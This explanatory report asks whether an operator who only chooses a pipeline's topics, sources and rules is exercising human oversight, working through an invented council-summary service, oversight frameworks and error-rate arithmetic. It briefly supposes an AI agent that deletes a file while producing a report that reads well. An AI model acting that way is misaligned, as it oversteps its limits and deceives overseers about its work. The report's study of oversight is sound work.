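# Does Choosing the Inputs Count as Human Oversight of an Automated Content Pipeline?

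## How a content pipeline works and where a person can step in

An automated content pipeline is a series of software steps that turns inputs such as data, documents or a task into published text, code or findings. News organisations use such pipelines to write up sports results and public meetings, and software companies and research groups use them to produce code and scientific results. People still take part in most pipelines, but in different ways. Some read every item before publication. Others choose the topics, sources or tasks and leave the rest, including publication, to the software. The person or organisation that sets up a pipeline and makes these choices is its operator. It is an open question whether making these choices amounts to human oversight, which in its plain sense means watching what a system does and being able to correct it.

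### A town-council summary service

Suppose one person runs a website that publishes short summaries of a town council's public meetings. Similar services exist. In December 2026, Columbia Journalism Review's *Automating Local News* described Daily News, a company whose software turns transcripts of municipal meetings and other government documents into articles for town-by-town publications. Thirty-four of its forty-five publications have a human editor. The other eleven carry the label "Automated edition: this paper has no local editor yet."

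In the invented town, the council votes five to two on a Tuesday night to postpone a decision on closing the branch library. By Wednesday morning, residents can read on the website that the council voted to close it. Between the meeting and the correction, the operator has several chances to step in, each with something different to look at.

The operator first selects a meeting. They might pick Tuesday's meeting from a calendar, or rely on a rule they wrote months ago that the service covers every full council meeting. Either way, the operator sees a date, a title and perhaps an agenda. The library is on the agenda, but the vote has not happened yet.

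Next the software fetches the town's transcript or makes one from the recording. The operator can choose to rely on the automatic transcript, the clerk's minutes (more reliable, but often weeks late) or both. Anyone who opens the transcript sees several hours of talk with mistakes in it. Nicholas De Leon, who runs a Tucson news site that drafts reports from meeting audio, has found that transcription software can mangle Spanish-language names, according to The Sam Ellis Show's *The Newsroom They're Trying to Build* (2026), the companion article to a podcast episode. A name transcribed wrongly will probably stay wrong in every later step. In the library case, the transcript is accurate and includes the word "postpone".

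Then the system drafts the summary and makes the mistake. A person can catch it in a minute or two by comparing the draft with the transcript, but not if their part ended with choosing the meeting, however carefully they chose. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes the general point that people who supervise AI systems have different information depending on their position, so a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of how it is carried out.

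Many pipelines run each draft through an automated checker, often another language model, that can block it. The operator can decide what the checker looks for and how bad a result must be to block a draft. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, 2026) describes an elaborate version for the medication instructions that patients take home after a consultation. The software scores each text for readability, faithfulness to the meaning of the source and factual consistency. A text goes to a human reviewer before release if it misses a threshold, contains a safety-critical passage or comes with high uncertainty. Other people monitor totals, such as the share of texts sent to review, and adjust the thresholds. The scores serve as warnings rather than final judgments, which seems wise because the paper reports no user study and the pipeline's rate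 of missed errors is unknown. In the council service, a reviewer at this stage would see only the drafts that the checker flags. The library summary could easily pass, since it has one wrong verb but the correct building, councillors and vote count.

Publication is the last point at which anyone can stop the text. The operator can approve each release or let the software publish on its own. De Leon does both on one site. He reads and edits the meeting reports before release, but nobody reads the assembled morning news roundup. The choice matters more when release is hard to undo. An operator can change a web page at any time but can't recall an email newsletter from readers' inboxes. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* treats a request for approval made after an irreversible action as notification rather than control.

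Correction comes last. The operator first sees the error when a librarian writes in on Wednesday afternoon to complain. The operator can then fix the page, add a notice and change the instructions so that future summaries distinguish a postponement from a decision. All of this depends on somebody noticing the error and reporting it, so an error about a subject few people follow, such as a drainage contract, might stand for years.

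### Five things that go by the name of input

Input control is a person's power to decide, before the system produces anything, what it works on and which standing rules it follows. An operator who claims to control the inputs could mean several things, some of which involve much more power than others. In the council service, input control has five parts.

| Kind of input | In the council-summary service | When the operator sets it |
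|---|---|---|
| Topic or task | Tuesday's council meeting | For each summary, or once as a rule |
| Sources | The transcript, the agenda, the clerk's minutes | Usually at the start |
| Standing instructions | Open with the votes; 300 words; leave out the names of private residents | At the start, with later revisions |
| Choice and configuration of the system | Which language model drafts, which checker tests, which tools they can use | At the start, and again when a supplier changes its product |
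| Publishing thresholds | The checker's score above which a draft goes out unread | At the start, ideally with adjustment after errors |

Picking the topic is the most visible of these choices and feels the most like editing, but it affects the wording least. If the operator picked Tuesday's meeting and left everything else at the supplier's default settings, someone else would have decided most of what determines the quality of the summary. Another operator may let a rule pick the meetings but have spent weeks on the instructions and the choice of sources.

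Thresholds are the hardest of these inputs to classify. The operator sets them in advance, like the others, but the program applies them to finished drafts. A strict threshold can therefore stop a bad summary, which a choice of topic cannot do. Output review means that a person examines what the system produced and can change or stop it. With a threshold, the program examines the draft, so this is not output review unless the draft is also sent to someone who reads it.

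### Templates, generative systems and agents

How much a person can settle in advance depends heavily on the kind of software that does the writing.

The oldest kind is the template system, which inserts data into fixed, human-written sentences, so the same data always produce the same text. *On Controlled Change* (Dodds, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) mentions two well-known cases from journalism: a Washington Post bot that posted scores and medal counts during the 2016 Olympics, and ReporterMate, which Guardian Australia used to publish an automatic article on political donations. A template for the council service might read: "The council voted [number] to [number] to [approve or reject] [proposal]." This template has no way to report a postponement, so it would get every postponement wrong, but anyone who reads it carefully can find that flaw before the service publishes anything.

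RADAR, a British agency that writes local stories from public data, organised its checking around this property. The Conversation reported in 2019 that one journalist read a sample of the finished articles, another traced the claims in a story back to the original data, and an editor checked the template's logic for errors and omissions. Most articles were published without anyone reading them first, but a person had written every sentence in them and an editor had considered how the sentences would combine. In a template system, then, controlling the inputs is close to controlling the text, as long as the data are right.

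A generative system, meaning software built on a language model, offers no such guarantee, because its input does not determine its text. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) describes the usual steps. The system converts a prompt into numbers, fetches documents that seem relevant, puts them in order, combines them with the prompt into one long context and generates new text from the whole. The model builds that text piece by piece, normally drawing each piece from a range of likely continuations. Two runs on the same council transcript can therefore produce different summaries, one with "postpone" and one with "close". An operator can reduce the variation by changing a setting, but even a repeatable result can't be known without running the system and reading the output, because there is no template to inspect.

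An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps without being told each one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes agents from fixed workflows and single prompts by their repeated cycle of gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome. If the operator asks an agent to keep residents informed about the library, it might search the council's calendar, open an old budget, find a planning document, write two articles and publish both. Here the agent chooses the meetings and sources, which the operator chose as inputs in the simpler service.

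Approving every step would restore the operator's control but defeat the purpose of automation. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's work into three phases: a person specifies the task and its limits, the agent acts, and the person inspects the result. Its example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. If she approves each reply, she is back to making the decisions one at a time and has lost the reason for having the agent. This argument favors putting human effort into the first and last phases rather than the middle one. An operator who specifies the task but never inspects the result takes part only in the first phase.

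### In, on and over the loop

Discussions of automation usually describe a person's place with a phrase such as "in the loop". The term comes from control engineering, where a sensor sends readings to a controller, the controller moves a machine, and the sensor measures the effect. *Humanwashing* (2026) reproduces an early diagram from Thomas Sheridan's work on supervisory control, in which a person is literally part of such a loop.

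With a human in the loop, a person approves each item. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines a person as in the loop of a decision process if the process cannot produce an output without that person's contribution, and compares the person to a gate. In the council service, this means no summary appears until the operator approves it. With a human on the loop, summaries appear by default, and the operator monitors them and can step in, which makes the person a switch. The difference can look small in practice, because a system with a human on the loop may wait ten minutes to see whether the operator objects before it publishes. But if the operator is asleep, that system still publishes every summary, while a system that requires approval publishes none.

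A human over the loop sets the aims and looks at totals. Baum, Kiener and colleagues trace this category to a taxonomy by Singh and Szajnfarber. In the council service, the operator would write the rules and read a monthly report with totals of, say, 60 summaries and two corrections. In a related category that Baum and Laux call anticipatory, a person sets limits before the system runs and revises them after inspecting how it behaved.

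Darapaneni and colleagues tabulate how each position typically fails. People in the loop start to approve without reading once the volume grows, which is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. People on the loop lose concentration or tire of alerts. People over the loop learn of problems late, and may never learn of harm to one individual, because one wrong summary barely changes a monthly total. Designers of agents tend to limit approval steps for reasons like these. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) found a human approval step in 36 per cent of the agent loops in a public collection, mostly where an action was destructive, financial, external or affected a live system.

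None of these positions exactly fits a person who only chooses the inputs. Over the loop is the nearest, but that position includes looking at results, at least in bulk. By Baum and Laux's definition, the same person can also be in the loop, depending on which decision is meant. They give the example of a self-driving car that cannot set or change its destination without the driver. The driver is in the loop for the destination and on the loop for the driving. An operator who picks each council meeting by hand is likewise in the loop for the choice of meeting, since no summary appears without it, but has no part in the wording. "There is a human in the loop" would be true of the service that misreported the library vote. *Humanwashing* criticizes such phrases for conveying little about what control a person actually has, and this case supports that criticism.

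### Why the question arises now

Publishers have released items that nobody read individually since at least the template bots. Now the sentences themselves may be ones that no person wrote or read, and there are a great many of them. *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Pew Research Center found strong signs of AI authorship in about a tenth of a random sample of web pages, and in over a third of the pages that had appeared since ChatGPT launched in late 2022. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) puts the share at about 9 per cent of new articles in American newspapers in the summer of 2025. *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (Kahn, 2026) cites a count of roughly 30 news outlets worldwide that are built around AI. These figures concern who or what wrote the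 text, not how much of it somebody read before release, and nobody seems to have a good estimate of that.

But the pressure to publish summaries without checking them increases as a service grows. If the council service covered twenty towns with three meetings a week each, and a proper check of a summary against its transcript took twenty minutes, checking them all would take twenty hours a week. A rule that selects all sixty meetings takes a minute to write and needs no extra work when the service adds another town. Competition adds to the pressure. Dan Kennedy, who writes about local news at Media Nation, reported in November 2026 that four AI news networks were covering the single town of Lexington, Massachusetts. Established publishers face it too. The Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, which draws on interviews with 20 media managers, describes human oversight as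 increasingly under pressure.

This report considers the case where a person chooses what the system works on, perhaps carefully and with good standing rules, but reads nothing before release. An automated checker may or may not run, and corrections remain possible afterwards. The person's choice could count as early oversight, or as a weaker kind of control that steers the system without watching it. It could also be neither, if it has too little effect on what goes wrong. The operator of the council service decides whether the service runs at all and can rewrite its rules any day, which supports calling the choice oversight. Yet on that Tuesday the operator had chosen the right meeting and an accurate transcript, and residents still read that their library was closing.

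## What oversight requires, and whether choosing inputs meets it

Researchers have tried to define human oversight exactly, partly because laws now require it for some AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) defines it as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law call for it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes oversight similarly, as people monitoring, validating, intervening in or overriding what an automated system does. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns et al., 2024) defines it more loosely, as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with authority to influence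 its operation or effects, for example by adjusting its parameters.

All of these definitions require that a person can find out what the system is doing and can act on it. Gaube and colleagues count any ongoing observation of a system against a benchmark as monitoring, including observation of totals. Their interventions range from correcting one output to redesigning the whole system. They also insist that somebody must have the job of oversight, so it cannot arise by accident. A person therefore oversees a system if it is their task to watch what it does, they get enough information to recognise a departure from the intended result, and they can then correct it, even if the correction comes late or only benefits the next case.

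Influence, design, delegation and accountability resemble oversight but differ from it. The town clerk influences the council summaries because the software reads her minutes, but she may not know that the software exists. The supplier's engineers design the software, which settles much of its behaviour before it runs. Redesign can be part of oversight, but only when something observed in use prompts it. The operator delegates the writing to the software, and people who delegate work may not check it afterwards. Sterz and colleagues take accountability to be an obligation to explain and justify one's conduct, and an operator can owe residents an explanation for a summary that the operator never read. They expect this obligation to make people more attentive, but add that someone who must file a report after every override may stop overriding.

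Gaube and colleagues separate a task layer, where people and the AI system do the work, from an oversight layer, where people watch the work and step in. One person can have a role in both. Their example is a radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool and also overrules its mistakes. Under this scheme, picking Tuesday's meeting seems to fall in the task layer because it is part of getting summaries made. The operator would enter the oversight layer only by looking at how the summaries turn out.

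### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person can reliably do this only when four conditions are all met.

| Condition | What the person needs | An operator who only chooses inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An action that makes a real difference to the system or its effects | Partly. They can stop the service or change its rules, but cannot pick out one bad summary before release |
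| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge to see the risk and to know which action would reduce it | No. They do not learn that the draft has the council voting to close the library |
| Self-control | The ability to decide on an action and carry it through | Yes |
| Fitting intentions | A real intention to reduce risk, with due regard to other interests | Usually |

An operator who only chooses inputs probably meets the self-control requirement better than a reviewer does, because choosing a meeting doesn't require staying alert for hours. Sterz and colleagues describe a person who fails to oversee a fleet of autonomous vehicles effectively because the job is so uneventful that their mind wanders. It is less clear that the operator has the right intentions. Sterz and colleagues warn of role conflicts, as when a manager has to hire the best candidates and also watch the hiring software for unfairness.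 An operator whose income grows with the number of towns covered has a similar conflict, because being more cautious means covering fewer towns.

The operator has real causal power because the off switch works. Sterz and colleagues contrast such power with "pseudo-options" such as a stop button that does not work. On that Tuesday night, though, the operator had no reason to use the switch. They may have known that such software sometimes misreports votes, which is enough to justify a warning label on the site but not enough to correct the library summary. Even an operator who had read the transcript would have known the right answer but not what the system was about to publish. Reading the transcript would still have had some value. Sterz and colleagues point out that understanding a system's input can matter as much as understanding its output, and a person who knows both can compare them.

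This result needs two qualifications. First, effectiveness comes in degrees, and the level a person needs depends on the setting, so general knowledge of how a system usually behaves might be enough for a list of dog-show winners. Second, Sterz and colleagues say their account is better for judging whether oversight is effective than whether something is oversight at all. An operator who lacks adequate epistemic access might therefore be overseeing the service badly rather than not overseeing it. Under the definitions, a reviewer who skims each draft and misses the wrong verb is still watching, though badly, but an operator who never receives a draft, score or complaint isn't watching.

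### Control without watching

The best argument for input control comes from a debate about weapons. Diplomats and campaigners have argued that people must keep "meaningful human control" over lethal force, but they haven't agreed on what that means. The philosopher Peter Asaro and others hold that a person has to decide on each attack close to the time it happens. But Roorda argues that nobody needs to be involved when the weapon engages if commanders have followed a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, because they will have chosen the weapon and the circumstances carefully enough that it behaves as they intend. On his view, if they deploy it in the wrong circumstances, they are clearly at fault. An operator who carefully chooses which council meeting to feed into a pipeline, and reads nothing it produces, is in almost exactly the same position as these commanders.

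In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) assess Roorda's argument using their own two conditions, tracking and tracing, and consider both necessary.

A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts, so that it would have behaved differently had those been different. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A clear illustration is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but relied on the snow in the background of most wolf photographs. It gave right answers but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The same test applies to the library summary. If the council really had voted to close the branch, the service would presumably have published the same sentence, in which case the sentence did not track the vote.

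This condition doesn't require anyone to read the output. A summariser that reliably distinguished postponements from decisions would track the vote even if nobody read its summaries, and the authors accept that "reliably" means meeting some reasonable threshold rather than perfection. Choosing the inputs can also help. The authors suggest keeping self-driving cars under control by giving them separate lanes, away from pedestrians they cannot handle, and an operator could likewise keep the service away from meetings with complicated motions. But they want the system's responsiveness to be demonstrable and verifiable, so somebody must have tested it.

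Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and also to understand that others may rightly blame them for its behaviour. The paper describes how this can fail even when everyone acts in good faith. The programmers know the machine's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the machine. The same could easily happen with a council service if the supplier knows how often its model confuses procedural motions but the operator, whose name is on the site, has never asked.

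They agree with Roorda that control does not require a person to act close to the event, but they doubt that following a procedure guarantees the understanding that tracing requires. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, on how much a general would have to weigh before deploying such a weapon, including its accuracy, its ability to operate within the law in that particular place, and its resistance to tampering. He also lists whether the staff could deactivate the weapon at once if conditions changed, so even this account of careful advance choice includes some provision for watching and stepping in.

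A well-informed operator with a well-tested system could meet both conditions without reading any of the summaries. Such an operator would have control in a morally serious sense but would not be exercising oversight.

### Open and closed loops

Engineers mark the difference with the terms "open loop" and "closed loop". On the Caltech page for their textbook on feedback, Åström and Murray call a system closed loop if its parts form a cycle, so that each influences the other, and open loop if something breaks the cycle. A boiler on a timer is open loop because it heats the house from six to eight however warm the rooms are. A thermostat closes the loop because the boiler and the room temperature then affect each other.

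Open loops need fewer parts than closed loops, and they work well enough where people already know roughly what result to expect. But an open-loop controller cannot correct its own errors or compensate for a disturbance, such as a window left open.

Gaube and colleagues model oversight as a closed loop. The overseer monitors the work, assesses the risks against the goals of oversight, decides whether to intervene, acts on that decision, and then monitors again, including the effect of any intervention. An operator who only chooses inputs resembles a timer, because the same rules go in each week even if every summary from the week before was wrong.

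A thermostat also shows that a closed loop need not contain a person. Somebody sets it to 20 degrees, and it then controls the heating on its own. An automated checker with a publishing threshold plays a similar role in a content pipeline. It stops certain errors, and an operator who sets the threshold well deserves credit for that. But this is automatic control, and it is only as good as its measurements. A thermostat next to the oven leaves the bedrooms cold, and the checker in the council service could pass the library summary for a similar reason.

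### Hiring as a form of control

Organisation theory gives more support to treating the choice of inputs as a form of control, since firms have always had to control work that managers cannot watch. Ouchi and Maguire (1975), in *Organizational Control*, distinguished behaviour control, in which a superior watches how people work, from output control, in which the superior measures what they produce. They studied employees at five levels of hierarchy and found that the two are not substitutes. Snell (1992), in *Control-Theory in Strategic Human-Resource Management*, examined how executives in 102 firms used three kinds of control: input, behaviour and output. In this literature the inputs are people, and a firm controls its results partly by selecting and training them.

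*A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (Ouchi, 1979) had already explained why this counts as control. An organisation can pay to find people who fit its needs, or it can take people who fit less well and pay for a system to instruct, monitor and evaluate them. A warehouse manager who promotes only committed workers to foreman needs much less surveillance. Hospitals rely on selection even more because nobody can easily audit the contribution of one nurse or doctor, so the professions spend years instilling skills and values before they certify anyone.

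Choosing a language model and writing its standing instructions are somewhat like hiring and training a reporter. Choosing Tuesday's meeting as the input is more like giving the reporter an assignment, which few managers would call supervision.

Ouchi thought that selection suits only some kinds of work, because the right form of control depends on how well managers understand the process and how well they can measure the result. In a tin-can plant they understand the process completely, so watching the machines and workers is enough. In a fashion boutique nobody can write rules for being a good buyer, but the shop can measure sales, markdowns and profit. The Apollo moon programme allowed both methods. A corporate research laboratory allows neither, because no rules produce discoveries and the value of a discovery may take decades to appear, so the organisation relies on careful recruitment,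 professional training and ritual instead.

A generative council service belongs with the boutique, because nobody can specify steps that guarantee a correct summary, but anyone with the transcript can tell whether a summary is correct. Under Ouchi's scheme, it therefore calls for output control. Operators who rely on selection alone do so because checking is expensive, which is a respectable reason but a different one from the laboratory's. Ouchi also warned that control through shared values is weak at monitoring and can drift far off course before anyone corrects it. Even in his purchasing department, where 22 people bought some 100,000 different items a year from about 3,000 manufacturers, officers compared bids and considered each supplier's past performance.

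### The argument in three premises

The case against counting input control as oversight is short:

1. To oversee a system, a person must be able to notice and correct a departure from the intended result.
2. Noticing a departure takes information about the system's output or about the process that led to it.
3. Choosing inputs supplies no such information.

Choosing inputs alone is therefore not oversight. Anyone who disagrees has to reject one of the premises, and each is open to objection.

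### Writing rules as oversight

Some AI researchers have used the word "oversight" for writing rules, without mentioning any need to notice problems. *Constitutional AI*, a 2022 paper by Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, is the best-known case. They wanted to train a model to be harmless without asking people to label harmful answers. People wrote a list of principles, the model used them to criticise and revise its own answers, and the researchers trained it on the revisions. They then trained it further, with rewards based on a model's judgments of which of two answers fitted the principles better. Bai and colleagues described the list as the only human oversight in the process. If that is right, an operator who writes good standing instructions for a council service oversees it too.

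The phrase makes most sense in light of how models were trained at the time. Earlier methods relied on large numbers of human judgments about individual answers, and machine-learning researchers commonly call any such human signal supervision. Bai and colleagues were describing how little of it their method needed to make a model harmless. They still had people compare the finished models' answers, which is how they knew the principles had an effect.

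A list of principles alone cannot show how far a model trained on it will follow it in situations the training did not cover, so researchers have to test the model. People can call rule-writing oversight, but they will then need another word for watching and correcting, which the council service lacks.

### Predictable systems

The second premise fails for a fully predictable system, because someone who can work out the result beforehand has no need to observe it. In Ouchi's tin-can plant, the manager still gets information about the process by having someone watch the machines and the workers, although Ouchi says that proper cans are certain to come out "even without looking". A template system comes closer to full predictability, since an editor can check its sentences in advance. The premise needs an exception for such systems, but the exception hardly applies to generative ones.

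A defender of input control could settle for predicting the service's error rate. Suppose the operator tries the service on 200 old meetings before launch, compares every summary with its transcript and finds one serious error. At 60 summaries a month, that rate would mean about one error every three months, which the operator might reasonably accept. The operator does learn something from this test, but by reading output. The estimate is also imprecise, because by the usual statistical standard one error in 200 is compatible with a true rate as high as 2.7 per cent, or more than one and a half errors a month. The rate may also change when the supplier updates the model or the clerk adopts a new format, and an operator who stopped checking summaries at launch would still believe the old figure.

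Mitchell and colleagues would instead make the premise stricter. They argue that reviewing output alone does not reliably catch the errors of AI agents, and that testing before deployment cannot cover everything an agent might do, so people have to assess its conduct while it runs. This is plausible for a long task with many hidden steps, where an agent may delete a file while producing a report that reads well. The claim seems too strong for a 300-word summary that can be checked against a transcript, since a quick comparison exposes a mistake like the one about the library. Oversight requires some information in both cases, but how much and what kind depend on what can go wrong.

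### Slow loops

Real operators usually keep responding to feedback after they choose the inputs, and this is the most serious difficulty for the argument. A librarian complains, the operator reads the complaint and rewrites the instructions, and the next summary that involves a postponement is correct. Information about the output has reached the person who chooses the inputs, which closes the feedback loop, though slowly.

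Gaube and colleagues would count this as oversight if the operator does it deliberately. They describe real-time oversight, in which a person stops or changes single outputs before they do harm, and systemic oversight, which aims to prevent future harm and may work on totals over days or weeks. An operator who reviews complaints and corrections every Friday and revises the rules accordingly is doing the systemic kind, but hearing about the library by chance from a neighbour doesn't qualify, at least until handling such reports becomes somebody's job.

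The third premise survives because the information in this case comes from the complaint, not from the choice of inputs. But the objection does show that choosing inputs can be one half of oversight, namely intervention. Rewriting an instruction, dropping an unreliable source or switching to another model can all correct a problem, and for a service with many summaries they may be more useful than fixing summaries one at a time. These changes count as oversight only when they respond to something that went wrong. Otherwise, the same edit is part of the design.

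A slow loop depends on the information it receives. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a problem of detecting signals, in which the relevant cues have to reach the overseer, who must then notice them and interpret them correctly. Complaints are an unreliable way to get those cues to the overseer. If the twenty-town version of the service, with its 60 summaries a week, gets three votes wrong each week and readers report one error in ten, the service will on average have published ten false summaries by the time the first report arrives, which takes more than three weeks. If readers never report a certain kind of error, the loop cannot correct it, however conscientiously the operator responds to complaints.

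Checking a small sample would change these figures considerably. If the operator compared ten of the 60 summaries each week, chosen at random, with their transcripts, the work would take a little over three hours. The chance of finding at least one of the three errors would be about 43 per cent in any week and 89 per cent within four weeks. Most false summaries would still go out unchecked, and the library's users might still have had the same trouble that Wednesday. But the operator would probably learn within a month that the service was reporting postponements as decisions, without waiting for a librarian to write in.

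## What choosing inputs can and cannot prevent

Choosing inputs can prevent errors whether or not it counts as oversight. An operator who excludes a risky subject, drops an unreliable source or publishes less will put fewer false items online, even without reading any drafts. Input control can also prevent a kind of failure that a careful reader of drafts would miss. It is more effective when the operator can foresee more of the risk and when the text follows closely from the input.

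### Excluding subjects, sources and volume

Excluding a subject is the surest way to avoid publishing a false article about it. The automated newsroom Redazione Zero bans certain subjects, and the operator of the council service might similarly exclude disciplinary hearings, where one wrong verb could defame a named employee. A reviewer can't guarantee the same protection, because anyone who reads drafts all day will eventually miss an error.

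Error rates vary with the material. Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting unsupported claims, tested language models in late 2025 on more than 7,700 articles. Each model had to summarise an article using only the information in it, and Vectara's own detector judged the summary. About half the articles were easy reading, such as a first-person piece on panic attacks. The rest were harder, such as a manual's explanation of how a chip's pins determine how it starts up. The models made more errors on the hard articles, and generally more on long articles than on short ones. An operator who gives a pipeline only short, simple texts can therefore expect fewer errors.

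Choosing better sources can prevent many errors at once. *AI-powered journalism*, an article on the trade site journalism.co.uk, reports that United Robots, a Swedish company that automates news, produced wrong headlines because its system contained wrong football scores. A more reliable results service would have prevented these errors, which an editor would not have caught by comparing the headlines with the scores in the system.

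The choice of system is also an input, and it may matter more than the choice of subject. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) compared how the assistants in three web browsers summarised the same 13,777 political articles from 15 American news outlets. A language model checked every sentence of the summaries against the article, and its verdicts matched those of human checkers on 94 per cent of a sample. On average, the article supported 88.3 per cent of the sentences in a summary from Microsoft Edge and 76.6 per cent in one from Google Chrome. The averages for 19 subjects differed much less, from 80.7 per cent for guns to 85.7 per cent for courts.

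*Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) also found a wide gap between tools. The study asked three tools about a collection of documents on the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States. Of the answers from ChatGPT and Gemini, 40 per cent contained at least one unsupported claim, compared with 13 per cent from NotebookLM, which attaches citations to its answers. These rates are rough because there were only 40 answers in total. Still, an operator may prevent more errors by spending an afternoon comparing products than by spending it choosing topics, although comparing products means reading some of their output.

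Publishing fewer items is a cruder way to reduce errors. A service that publishes half as many items of the same kind will publish about half as many errors, and any reviewers will have more time for each item.

### Omissions that a reader of the draft cannot see

A person who checks a draft against its sources can find false statements, but not a document the system never fetched. Suppose the lease on the branch library runs out in March, and only last year's property report mentions this. A summary of Tuesday's council meeting could match the transcript in every detail and still mislead residents about how long the library is likely to stay open. The operator could have prevented this by adding the council's property reports to the sources.

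In *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*, Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026) argue that checking an AI system's output cannot reveal relevant sources the system never retrieved. They interviewed 16 media professionals from public, commercial and state-affiliated organisations in Germany, China and Malaysia, including journalists, managers, technical staff and a legal specialist. One journalist in China reported that her AI tool could not find Arabic material on a Middle Eastern foundation, or posts on the WeChat accounts where many Chinese companies publish announcements. When she researched a topic she had covered before, the tool returned only her own earlier work.

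Most interviewees treated such gaps as technical faults that they could fix with a better prompt or a manual search. Yu and colleagues think the gaps also affect which sources and points of view reach the public. They say an editor can at least see bias in AI-generated pictures, whereas an omission from research "leaves no trace in the output".

After the interviews, the researchers ran a small test on 31 October 2026, giving four research tasks to GPT-6, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3. One task asked how long a German plant's groundwater permit would last and how much water the plant could extract. The investigative outlet CORRECTIV had published the answer in a freely available article. Without a link, GPT-6 and Claude reported that they could not find the figures, while Gemini gave 2040 and 450,000 cubic metres a year. When given the article's address, all three systems gave the correct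 answer of 2042 and 1.3 million cubic metres.

Giving the models a web address did not always help. Another task was to find an estimate of heatwave deaths in a supplementary table of a Chinese study. With the address, GPT-6 found the figure, Claude could not open the file and Gemini answered without it. For posts on Facebook and WeChat, the models reported in five of six responses that the content was inaccessible. Four tasks can show how such omissions arise but not how common they are, and the researchers did not run the same searches on an ordinary search engine for comparison.

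The CORRECTIV case is good evidence for input control, but it depended on someone knowing that the article existed. An operator who doesn't know about the property report can't add it to the sources, while a reviewer who has read it might notice that the draft omits the lease. Knowledge of the subject prevents the omission, and either of them could have it. The operator's advantage is that adding the report once improves every later summary about the library.

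Choosing sources can also cause omissions. Yu and colleagues warn that people who customise their tools may reinforce the sources and framings they already know. An operator who allows only official documents for the sake of accuracy will also exclude a residents' group that disputes them.

### How much selection can achieve

Suppose a pipeline publishes 100 items a day. Twenty are about health, and 8 per cent of those are wrong. The other 80 are routine, and 2 per cent of those are wrong. These invented figures give an average of 1.6 wrong health items and 1.6 wrong routine items a day, so the overall error rate is 3.2 per cent. If the operator replaces the health items with routine ones, the rate falls to 2 per cent, so this one decision removes more than a third of the errors.

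Two wrong items a day remain, or 730 a year. Choosing between subjects cannot reduce that number further, because every remaining item carries the same risk. The operator has also given up more than 18 correct health items a day to avoid fewer than two wrong ones. A reviewer who read the 20 health drafts and caught three-quarters of their errors would also have brought the total down to two a day, and readers would have kept their health news.

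The law of total variance, a standard result in probability, measures how well the subject predicts which items are wrong. Let X be 1 if an item is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let T be its subject. Then:

Var(X) = Var(E[X | T]) + E[Var(X | T)]

The first term on the right is the variation between subjects, and the second is the variation among items on the same subject. For an outcome with probability p, the total variance is p(1 − p), which here is 0.032 × 0.968 = 0.030976. The variation between subjects comes from how far each subject's error rate lies from the average, weighted by its share of the items:

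0.2 × (0.08 − 0.032)² + 0.8 × (0.02 − 0.032)² = 0.000576

An item's subject accounts for about 1.9 per cent of the variation in whether the item is wrong (0.000576 / 0.030976 = 0.0186). The other 98.1 per cent is variation among items on the same subject.

This small share is compatible with the large drop in errors. When errors are rare, most items are correct even in the riskiest group, so an item's group does little to predict whether that item is wrong. Someone who assumed that every health item was wrong would be mistaken about 92 per cent of them and would miss the half of all errors that occur in routine items. Selection can reduce only the risk that the operator can predict from the input. In the library case, the operator chose an ordinary council meeting as the input before the vote to postpone had happened.

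In real data, the subject may predict even less. In the browser study, the share of sentences that the article did not support averaged 17.2 per cent and ranged from 14.3 to 19.3 per cent across subjects. Even if every subject were at one end of that range or the other, subject would explain only about 0.4 per cent of the variation in whether sentences were supported. But all those articles were political, and a service that covers both football results and drug safety would probably show larger differences between subjects.

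Operators can also misjudge which inputs are risky. *On-Premise AI for the Newsroom* (2025) tested small language models on two document collections, one of specialised legal and business papers about Trump and Scotland, the other about AI and the environment. On an index where higher scores mean more severe unsupported claims, GPT-OSS 20B scored 1.50 on the first collection and 22.50 on the second. The second subject probably appeared often in its training data, and the model referred to facts and documents that its search had not retrieved. An operator who dropped the obscure legal papers and kept the familiar subject would have made this model's results worse.

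### Checking templates and data in advance

Controlling the inputs can prevent far more when the software fills in a template. At RADAR, the British local-news agency, a journalist finds a government dataset with figures for each area and works out which stories it could support. The journalist then interviews sources for national context and writes a template. One on ageing populations, for example, gives readers in Luton and Bristol different figures and sentences about where they live. The Conversation reported in 2019 that six journalists produced about 8,000 articles a month this way, or more than 1,300 each. The journalists can check their templates, even though that is too many articles for anyone to check closely.

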